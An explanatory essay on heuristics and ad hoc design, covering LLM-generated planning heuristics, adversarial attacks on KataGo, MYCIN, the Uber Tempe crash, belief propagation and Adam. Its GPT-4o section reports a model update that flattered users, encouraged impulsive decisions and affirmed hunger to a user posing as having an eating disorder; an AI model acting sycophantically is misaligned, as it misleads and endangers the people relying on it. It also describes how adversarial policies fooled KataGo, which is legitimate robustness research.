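Because guiding a search is separate from ensuring that its result is correct, the guidance can come from an untrusted source. In classical planning, a program is given a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with known effects, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Language models, which are neural networks that generate text and code, often write invalid plans when asked for plans directly. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) instead asked them to write functions that guide the search.

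For each type of planning problem, Corrêa and colleagues gave the model a formal description, the smallest and largest training tasks, example functions for two other types of problem, and a list of common pitfalls. The model wrote 25 functions in Python. The researchers ran them all on the training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. For rearranging stacks of blocks, the chosen function from the model DeepSeek R1 adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it.

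That function can overestimate, so A* would not be guaranteed to find a shortest plan with it. Corrêa and colleagues instead used greedy best-first search, which ignores *g* and always extends the state with the lowest *h*, and they accepted plans of any length. The planner works out the effect of each action and tests whether the goal holds, so any plan it returns is valid, whatever values the function gives. Of the functions DeepSeek R1 wrote, 8.5% crashed on every training task, and the selection step discarded them.

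The test set had 720 tasks, many of them far larger than any in training. The largest block-stacking task had 488 blocks, against 29 in training. The planner solved 373 tasks with DeepSeek R1's functions and 243 with FF, a widely used general-purpose function. The best function from conventional machine learning solved 371, using a much faster planner. DeepSeek R1's functions did worse than FF on one type of problem, Floortile, where they solved 4 tasks to FF's 10. On another, Miconic, they led to several plans of up to 1,500 steps, while FF's plans never exceeded 800. A poor estimate here can therefore make the plan longer and the search slower, but the plan is still valid.

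Whether greedy best-first search finds a plan depends on its implementation. The textbook gives a map on which a simple version cycles forever among points that look close to the goal. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, note that the search is complete with any function, provided that it eventually expands every state it generates. They then tried the same kinds of functions with hill climbing, which lacks this guarantee. Hill climbing moves from the current state to a neighbour with a lower *h*, keeps no list of alternatives, and stops if there is no such neighbour. The numbers of tasks solved, out of 900 with five minutes for each, were as follows:

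| Function | Greedy best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 from a language model | 573 | 430 |
| Repaired for hill climbing | not reported | 623.3 (average of three runs) |

FF is equally accurate in both columns. Its errors mostly cost time in the first and mostly cost the answer in the second.

The functions in the last row came from a repair loop. Pereira and colleagues wanted functions for which every non-goal state that hill climbing can reach has a neighbour with a lower *h*. Since *h* then falls at each step and the number of states is finite, hill climbing must reach the goal. A program searched the training tasks for violations of this property and sent the first one it found back to the language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote a new version of the function.

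In one case, two blocks had to swap places and each was in the other's way. The first function valued this state at 4 and the state after either useful first move at 5, so hill climbing, which needed a lower value, made no move. The final version detected the deadlock in advance and valued the first state at 6, so moving to a state valued at 5 counted as progress. On average the loop needed 3.4 functions per type of problem, compared with the fixed 25.

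In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once. Every other run found a plan or ran out of time. This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the property holds on new tasks. The checking program tested functions only on training tasks, and it passed a function if it found no violation within 30 seconds.

### When the estimate stands in for the rest of the game

Chess and Go programs usually can't search to the end of the game. The chess program Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 searches a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and assumes that each side will choose its best moves according to those estimates.

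Suppose a program is choosing between two moves and looks only as far as the opponent's reply. After the first move, the opponent has two replies, which leave the program with estimated winning chances of 0.9 and 0.8. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to 0.8, so the program rates the first move 0.8. After the second move the estimates are 0.7 and 0.6, so the program rates it 0.6 and plays the first move. But if the position estimated at 0.8 is actually lost, because of a capture a few moves beyond where the search stopped, no later step in the search corrects the estimate, and the program has chosen a losing move over a decent one.

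A* doesn't have this problem when it returns a path, because by then it has followed every link in that path and *g* contains the whole cost. The game program has to choose a move while it still has only estimates.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network, trained on games KataGo played against itself, identifies promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search repeatedly follows a line of play to a new position, gets the network's estimate for it, and uses that estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a "visit".

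Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It used that network to predict KataGo's replies during search, and it learned only from its own moves. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

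The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting they judge much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

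KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. This helps to explain why extra search was such a weak defence. If the network misjudges almost every position until the capture is imminent, evaluating thousands more positions mostly repeats the same error. The extra search helps only where it extends as far as the capture.

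People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and newer versions soon beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this and two other defences would hold against attackers trained to get round them. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional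 networks that KataGo and similar programs use. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might have trouble with a ring that spans much of it.

| Defence | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
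| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table almost stopped winning once the defender searched more, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But none of the three defences stopped new attacks, most of which were variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents with its own habits, so the training does little to make it explore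 positions that both sides misjudge.

Later work has improved the estimate itself. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two types of layer and is better at judging which side will own the stones in ring positions. However, the paper takes these positions from the existing collection of attack games, and Tseng's results suggest that known attacks are easier to defend against than new ones.

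KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone advantage, as The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). He had asked for the handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Pelrine, who knew about one flaw, could give an earlier version nine stones and still win. A month after Shin's match, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people can still beat top programs by deliberately playing senseless moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is anecdotal, but it fits the earlier results.

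### Judging a system that searches

A theorem or a checker may show whether a guided search returns a correct answer, but usually only experience with similar problems shows how long the search will take. A buyer who hears that a planner "uses heuristics" should therefore ask what the planner verifies before it returns a plan and how often it runs out of time.

The time limit also matters for safety. Suppose a warehouse robot runs A* with an admissible estimate but has to move every tenth of a second. If the search hasn't finished, the robot might follow whichever unfinished path has the lowest *f*. Like the chess program, it is then acting on an estimate of what it hasn't yet searched, and the proof that A* finds a cheapest path no longer applies. A designer can avoid this by having the robot stay where it is until the search finishes, if standing still is safe.

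Before using an estimate *h*, an engineer can test whether it is admissible by solving small problems exactly and comparing the true costs with *h*. A single overestimate shows that the guarantee doesn't hold, and *w* must be at least the largest ratio of *h* to true cost found. Deriving *h* from a simpler problem proves admissibility, which no number of successful tests can do.

Errors are harder to find in game programs, because the dangerous positions are those where the estimate stays wrong for longer than the search can look ahead, and ordinary play may rarely reach them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its flaws. Their ring attacker found one after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

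## Ad hoc design

The rule about passing that Wang and colleagues added to KataGo is ad hoc. It stopped an attack that relied on early passing, but nobody derived it from a theory of good Go play.

An ad hoc component can look just like a rule of thumb, which has a record of working, sometimes a long one. But the component may be only a day old, and the only evidence for it may be that the program passed a test it had been failing after the component was added.

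A derivation is useful largely because it comes with a list of assumptions, so anyone who changes the system later can check whether they still hold. An ad hoc component also depends on assumptions, but they are unwritten and often unknown.

### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters. In the mid-1970s Roger Schank, who worked on language processing, named the two sides "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted theory first, and built programs on logic or some other formal system so that they could prove what the programs did. Scruffies, including Schank, built whatever produced the right behaviour and relied on testing and long hours of adjustment. Schank counted Newell and Simon among the neats. Minsky's laboratory at MIT was the best-known home of the scruffies.

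Much of the dispute is about whether intelligence has a compact description from which anyone could derive a program. Minsky thought it didn't. He described the mind as many different mechanisms with no single principle behind them, and if he was right, the derivation that neats wanted doesn't exist. Nils Nilsson, one of the inventors of A*, told the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1983 that the field needed both approaches. He thought ad hoc structures were useful, but that most of them come from the subject a program deals with. A leading textbook announced "the victory of the neats" in 2003 but had reversed that judgment by 2021, since engineers find training recipes for deep learning largely by trial and error.

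### MYCIN's certainty factors

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a medical expert system, in the early 1970s. It used about 600 rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. The rules were rules of thumb from specialists. A rule might connect bacteria that grow in clumps with *Staphylococcus*. But MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, had to invent the arithmetic that combined the rules.

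They gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change one's belief in the hypothesis. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. If two rules support the same hypothesis with positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

The second rule therefore adds a fraction *b* of the difference between the first rule's factor and 1. For example, two factors of 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84.

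Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined certainty factors in terms of probability. Under their definition, positive evidence with a factor of 0.7 moves the probability 70% of the way to 1, and negative evidence with a factor of −0.5 moves it halfway to 0. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1986 paper that went online in 2013, Heckerman (2013) shows that this definition makes the result depend on the order of the evidence. A probability that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.82 and then 0.41 if the positive evidence comes first, but to 0.2 and then 0.76 if the negative evidence comes first.

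The designers couldn't derive an exact combining formula from their definition. They carefully chose an ad hoc formula that had properties they wanted, including that the order of combination should not matter.

### What the formula assumes

MYCIN's formula overstates the support for a hypothesis when the second piece of evidence repeats the first. Suppose a laboratory result supports a hypothesis with a factor of 0.6 and reaches the program twice, once from the laboratory and once from a doctor's note. The support should stay at 0.6, but the formula gives 0.84, and a third copy raises it to 0.936.

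Heckerman used the *likelihood ratio* to work out when the formula is right. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio. Two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by both ratios if they are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of the other.

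Now let a positive factor *a* stand for a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *a*). For two independent pieces of evidence, the combined factor *c* must satisfy

1/(1 − *c*) = 1/(1 − *a*) × 1/(1 − *b*)

Solving for *c* gives *c* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is the same as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). So MYCIN's formula agrees exactly with probability theory under one interpretation of certainty factors. Under this interpretation, a factor of 0.6 means that the evidence is 2.5 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

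The table shows what repetition does to a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 10%.

| Copies of one result | MYCIN's factor | Probability it implies | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.936 | 63% | 22% |

Exact copies are easy to spot, but partial overlap is harder. For example, a fever and a high white-cell count can both come from the same inflammation, whatever its cause.

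The independence assumption also fails when there are more than two possible answers, as when a program has to identify a bacterium. Suppose the cause must be A, B or C, and some finding is common with A but rare with B. The formula requires that, once we know the cause is not C, no other evidence affects how probable the finding is. But a test that then rules out B leaves only A, which makes the finding more likely. The requirement could hold only if the finding were equally common with A and B, and then the finding would not help tell them apart.

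MYCIN also had to handle chains, where one conclusion serves as evidence for another. Its formula multiplied the factors for the two steps, counting the first as zero if it was negative. In Heckerman's example, being an extrovert supports the conclusion that someone does social work with a factor of 0.4, and not being an extrovert counts against it with −0.4. A liking for solo backpacking counts against being an extrovert with −0.5. Probability theory gives −0.2 for social work, while MYCIN's formula gives 0 because it ignores evidence against the middle step. Heckerman found that no probabilistic reading fits this part of the scheme. He also mentions other ad hoc procedures that the designers added for cases where evidence could reach a conclusion by several routes.

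### Why MYCIN's advice was good anyway

These faults did surprisingly little damage to MYCIN's recommendations. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists in infectious disease judged recommendations for ten patients without knowing which came from the program. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

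Heckerman suggests that MYCIN did so well, despite breaking many of the conditions for its own arithmetic, because the details of the arithmetic hardly mattered. He cites an analysis by Cooper and Clancey, who changed the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules and found that its performance did not depend strongly on them. This makes sense if many different numbers lead to the same choice of drug. It also means that MYCIN's performance came mostly from the physicians' rules.

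The evaluation supports MYCIN as a whole, on ten cases, but barely supports its certainty-factor formula. This became important when the researchers removed the medical rules and offered the rest as EMYCIN, a shell for building expert systems in other fields. Engineers who used EMYCIN got the ad hoc formula without the medical rules that had accounted for most of MYCIN's performance. In a field where a decision depends on whether the factor is 0.84 or 0.6, counting the same evidence twice could change the answer.

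### The Tempe crash

MYCIN's combining formula failed when its inputs overlapped. A system with several ad hoc components can also fail when one component removes something that another depends on.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise the car. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system reported no faults during the trip.

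Two features of the software explain much of what followed. One was how it predicted an object's path, which it did from the object's type and past positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions and started again. This is defensible if a new label means that the sensors had mixed up two objects, but harmful if the software keeps reclassifying a single object. Objects labelled "other" had no expected destination, so the software treated them as stationary.

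The other feature restricted braking. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software therefore limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) and how quickly braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

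The data the car recorded show how these features worked together.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
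| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the pause ends and an alarm sounds |

A person who walks across a road for five seconds follows an obvious path, but the software kept erasing the tracking history that showed it. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 45 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding its braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 20 metres away and needed about 40. Losing the tracking history therefore turned a situation that called for ordinary firm braking into an emergency, and the software didn't brake in emergencies.

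The software was also unlikely to brake hard after the one-second pause. It would do so only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision, but the pause began only when those limits were already too low for that, and by the end of it the car was closer. Hard braking could therefore follow only if the hazard had moved away or had been less serious than it seemed. If a person stayed in the car's path, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gradually.

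Uber had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. In autumn 2017, after a tablet made it easier to log events, Uber had gone from two people per car to one so that it could run more cars.

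That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. On that finding, the software's features were not sufficient to cause the death, but they made the outcome depend on one person's attention, and Uber had few effective safeguards against inattention.

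Each decision had a reason. Uber's concern about sudden braking had some basis, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though this can happen without hard braking. Its fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times. But the pause relied on an alert operator and on the tracking recognising dangers early enough for true emergencies to be rare. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking meant relying on Uber's own, which the pause had weakened.

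Uber later removed the pause, kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. The company made these changes together, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of each one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45.

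### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

Testing each of Uber's changes separately would not have shown how they behaved together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten changes need only ten separate tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT.

The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

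OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company does not derive the mix of signals from it. OpenAI calls the choice of signals a difficult question and says it is always experimenting with new ones.

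The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal rates an honest, critical reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two new changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.25. If each change is tested separately, the honest reply stays 0.15 ahead, so neither test shows a reversal. Together, the changes put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead, and training makes flattery more common.

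OpenAI's account is the best evidence available, but it's a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's simpler explanation from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users, and these users were not malicious. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well on that measure.

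Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good results. It released the update, finishing on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### The defence of ad hoc design

Ad hoc design is fast, and the alternative may be to have no system at all. MYCIN's designers argued that using probability properly would require either unrealistic assumptions of independence or far more numbers than experts could supply. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, and without independence each combination could need its own probability for every bacterium. With certainty factors, ten numbers per bacterium would be enough. Heckerman's analysis weakens this argument by showing that the designers had unintentionally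 assumed independence anyway. Still, they built a working program without waiting for such an analysis.

Later theory can also show that an ad hoc method was sound. Engineers successfully used loopy belief propagation, which passes probabilities around a network, before anyone could explain why it worked. In MYCIN's case, Heckerman proved that any smooth probabilistic measure with the properties the designers wanted amounts to adding up the logarithms of likelihood ratios, so a few sensible requirements had left them little room to go wrong. The philosopher Charles Peirce had recommended these logarithms in 1878, and Alan Turing and others later rediscovered them.

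That result suggests that writing down what a component should do before choosing its form is an easy way to improve on pure trial and error. Shortliffe and Buchanan had done this for their formula for combining evidence that bears on the same hypothesis, and it turned out to be right under a definite assumption. They stated no requirements for their formula for chains of reasoning, which has no probabilistic reading. Two formulas from one program are only weak evidence for this approach. Vindicated methods are also a biased sample, since few people go back to prove theorems about an ad hoc method that failed.

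### Reliability, safety and what to look for

A good record for a system with ad hoc parts is evidence about the whole combination as it ran at the time. It is weaker evidence about any one part, and a change elsewhere in the system can make it out of date. Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because an unknown share of them were made with two people in the car.

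Ad hoc design can be unsafe because designers fix the problems they encounter, which are mostly the frequent ones. Engineers who test cars see many false alarms but hardly ever a person in the road at night. A fix for false alarms will therefore look successful long before anyone sees the harm it does in a real emergency. The harm also depends on whether the mistake can be undone. OpenAI could restore the old model within about a day, but that did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

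To predict the failures, an engineer has to reconstruct the assumptions that nobody wrote down. The engineer can ask what each part depends on from the other parts and from the people around it, then test the system without it. Entering the same laboratory result twice would have exposed MYCIN's double counting without any probability theory. Simulating a pedestrian whose label kept changing would have tested Uber's tracking and its braking pause together. Such tests are easy to run once someone has thought of them, but recognizing a risk doesn't ensure that anyone tests for it. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and research on related problems was under way, but none of this had yet led to a test that a new version had to pass.

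## Using a method where its guarantee does not apply

MYCIN's designers had no theorem to justify their formula. Other methods have one, but people often use them where the theorem's assumptions fail. Lenat counted this among the ways new heuristics arise. In his example of the infinite series, however, mathematicians used the borrowed method only to guess a value, which they then proved correct. Programs that use a method outside its guaranteed scope usually act on the guess without proving it.

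Sometimes engineers know that an assumption fails and use the method anyway because the results are good. Sometimes the theorem itself is false, so meeting its assumptions doesn't guarantee the result. And sometimes the assumptions hold when a system goes into service but later stop holding without anyone noticing.

### Belief propagation on networks with loops

A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain variable, such as a disease or a symptom, and a link wherever one variable directly affects the probability of another. Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, calculates the probability of each variable given some observations. In every round, each node sends each neighbour a message that summarises the evidence it has received from elsewhere.

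If the network has no loops, each link is the only connection between the parts on either side of it. A message along the link can summarise everything on one side, no evidence arrives twice, and the final probabilities are exact. In a network with a loop, evidence can return to where it started and be counted again as if it were new, which is the same double counting that affected MYCIN.

Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, and each link between two of them favours agreement over disagreement by 9 to 1. The only evidence is an observation that makes "yes" twice as probable as "no" for A. The correct probability of "yes" for A is 67%, and belief propagation gives 67% if the only links are A–B and B–C. If we add a link from C to A, the correct answer stays the same, but the evidence returns to A from both directions. Belief propagation then gives 80% after one trip round the loop and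 84% after two, and it settles at 87%.

Pearl had warned about using belief propagation on networks with loops, but he still thought it worth trying as an approximation. Exact calculation on large networks can take too long to be practical. The method had also already worked well in turbo codes, which correct errors in transmitted data and come close to the theoretical limit. Researchers found that the procedure for decoding these codes was equivalent to belief propagation on a network with loops.

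In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, a 1999 paper posted online in 2013, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) tested whether belief propagation also worked where its guarantee does not apply. They compared its answers with exact ones on four kinds of network, all with many loops.

| Network | What it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Layers like those used in image analysis, with random probabilities | Always settled, in 10.2 rounds on average, close to the exact answers |
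| toyQMR | Small random networks of diseases and symptoms | Always settled, in 8.65 rounds on average, close to the exact answers |
| ALARM | Monitoring of patients in intensive care | Always settled, in 14.55 rounds on average, close to the exact answers |
| QMR-DT | About 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Did not settle in any of four cases |

On QMR-DT, the probability of nearly every disease oscillated between two very different values, and the correct value did not always lie between them. Each disease in QMR-DT has a probability of around one in a thousand before any findings. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these probabilities with random ones between 0 and 1, all four cases settled on good answers, so the network's size alone did not cause the oscillation. Low probabilities also made the small toyQMR networks oscillate. A patient with many positive findings is very untypical when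 every disease is rare, but the researchers concluded that this was not the cause, because PYRAMID still settled when they gave it untypical observations.

Murphy and colleagues then tried to stop the oscillation by blending each message with the one from the previous round. This often worked, but in several cases the program settled on badly wrong probabilities, which hid the failure. Without blending, a user can see within a few rounds that the method isn't settling, and the researchers suggest using this as a test of whether the method suits a problem. In all their experiments, the unmodified method gave good answers whenever it settled. But it can also settle on a wrong answer, as it does in the loop of A, B and C, where it gives 87% instead of 67%.

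Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss offered a partial explanation soon afterwards. In statistical physics, the correct probabilities are those that minimise a quantity called the free energy. Hans Bethe's approximation to it uses only single variables and linked pairs, and is exact when there are no loops. Yedidia and his colleagues showed that belief propagation can settle only where Bethe's free energy is level, as at a minimum. So a run that settles has found a candidate solution to an approximate version of the problem. This helps explain why the answers are often good, but it doesn't guarantee that a run will settle or limit how wrong the answer can be.

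### Adam and the false theorem

The theorem behind loopy belief propagation is true but covers only networks without loops, whereas the original theorem about Adam, a method for training neural networks, was false.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it does on examples. The *gradient* shows how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent, the basic method, moves each parameter against its gradient, by an amount proportional to it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

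*m* = β₁ × (old *m*) + (1 − β₁) × *g*

*v* = β₂ × (old *v*) + (1 − β₂) × *g*²

The parameter then moves by −α × *m*/√*v*, where α is the step size. Dividing by √*v* keeps the moves similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. The full method also corrects for starting both averages at zero.

Kingma and Ba's theorem concerned *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate dips where training could get stuck. Under the theorem, if the gradients stay within limits and the steps shrink over time, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. The difference between the two is the average *regret*. Kingma and Ba noted that their analysis did not apply to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but found that Adam often did better than other methods at training them.

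*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first published in 2018) showed that the theorem fails even for convex losses. In a version of its counterexample, a single parameter *x* can take any value from −1 to 1, and the loss at each step is a straight line in *x*, with slopes that repeat in the order 3, −1, −1. Over three steps the losses add up to 3*x* − *x* − *x* = *x*, so the best choice is *x* = −1. If β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, *v* soon settles into a cycle of about 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1, and the moves are as follows, in multiples of α.

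| | Slope 3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 left | 1 right | 1 right | 1 left |
| Adam | 1.05 left | 0.76 right | 0.97 right | 0.68 right |

Adam divides the one large gradient by a large number and the two small ones by smaller numbers, so it drifts to *x* = 1, the worst value available. Kingma and Ba assumed in their proof that α/√*v* never increases, but it rises whenever *v* falls. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that uses the largest *v* so far in place of the current one. In this example, AMSGrad would move 1.05 to the left and then 0.35 to the right twice, for a net move of 0.35 to the left, which is the correct direction.

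They also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ less than √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. Engineers normally choose settings in this range. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026), the language model BERT used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, while GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then find a problem on which Adam fails, whereas engineers start with a problem and then adjust the settings. Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam approaches the neighbourhood of a point where the loss is level if β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem and β₁ is less than √β₂. This result also covers non-convex losses. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge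 to infinity. They also trained networks on two image datasets, using 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each. Almost any β₁ worked well if β₂ was large, while the loss was about 1.4 times higher where both were small.

This result brings theory much closer to practice, but a point where the loss is level may not be a good one. The proof also assumes that gradients change smoothly, whereas many networks, including those in Kingma and Ba's experiments, have units whose gradients jump. Engineers usually don't know the threshold for β₂ in advance either. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, a longer journal version of the paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) advise raising β₂ if training goes badly, especially when each step uses few examples.

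Heilman and Mohanty have since found failures for every fixed pair of settings, using slopes of slightly more than 2, −1 and −1. They also argue that the proof of divergence in the journal version seems to cover only some of the settings it claims, and they suggest a repair. Their own counterexample has limited practical importance. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999, a rough calculation shows the large slope must be below about 2.00075, so Adam's average loss exceeds the best possible by at most about 0.0005.

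Kingma and Ba's mistake seems to have done little harm, because engineers could see whether the loss was falling and didn't have to rely on the theorem. But they couldn't tell how much lower another method would have brought it. Reddi and colleagues mention poor convergence in practice when large, informative gradients are rare, as in tasks with very many possible outputs.

### Conformal prediction when conditions change

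Conformal prediction puts an interval around a prediction so that the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee is proven, and the conditions under which it holds are clear.

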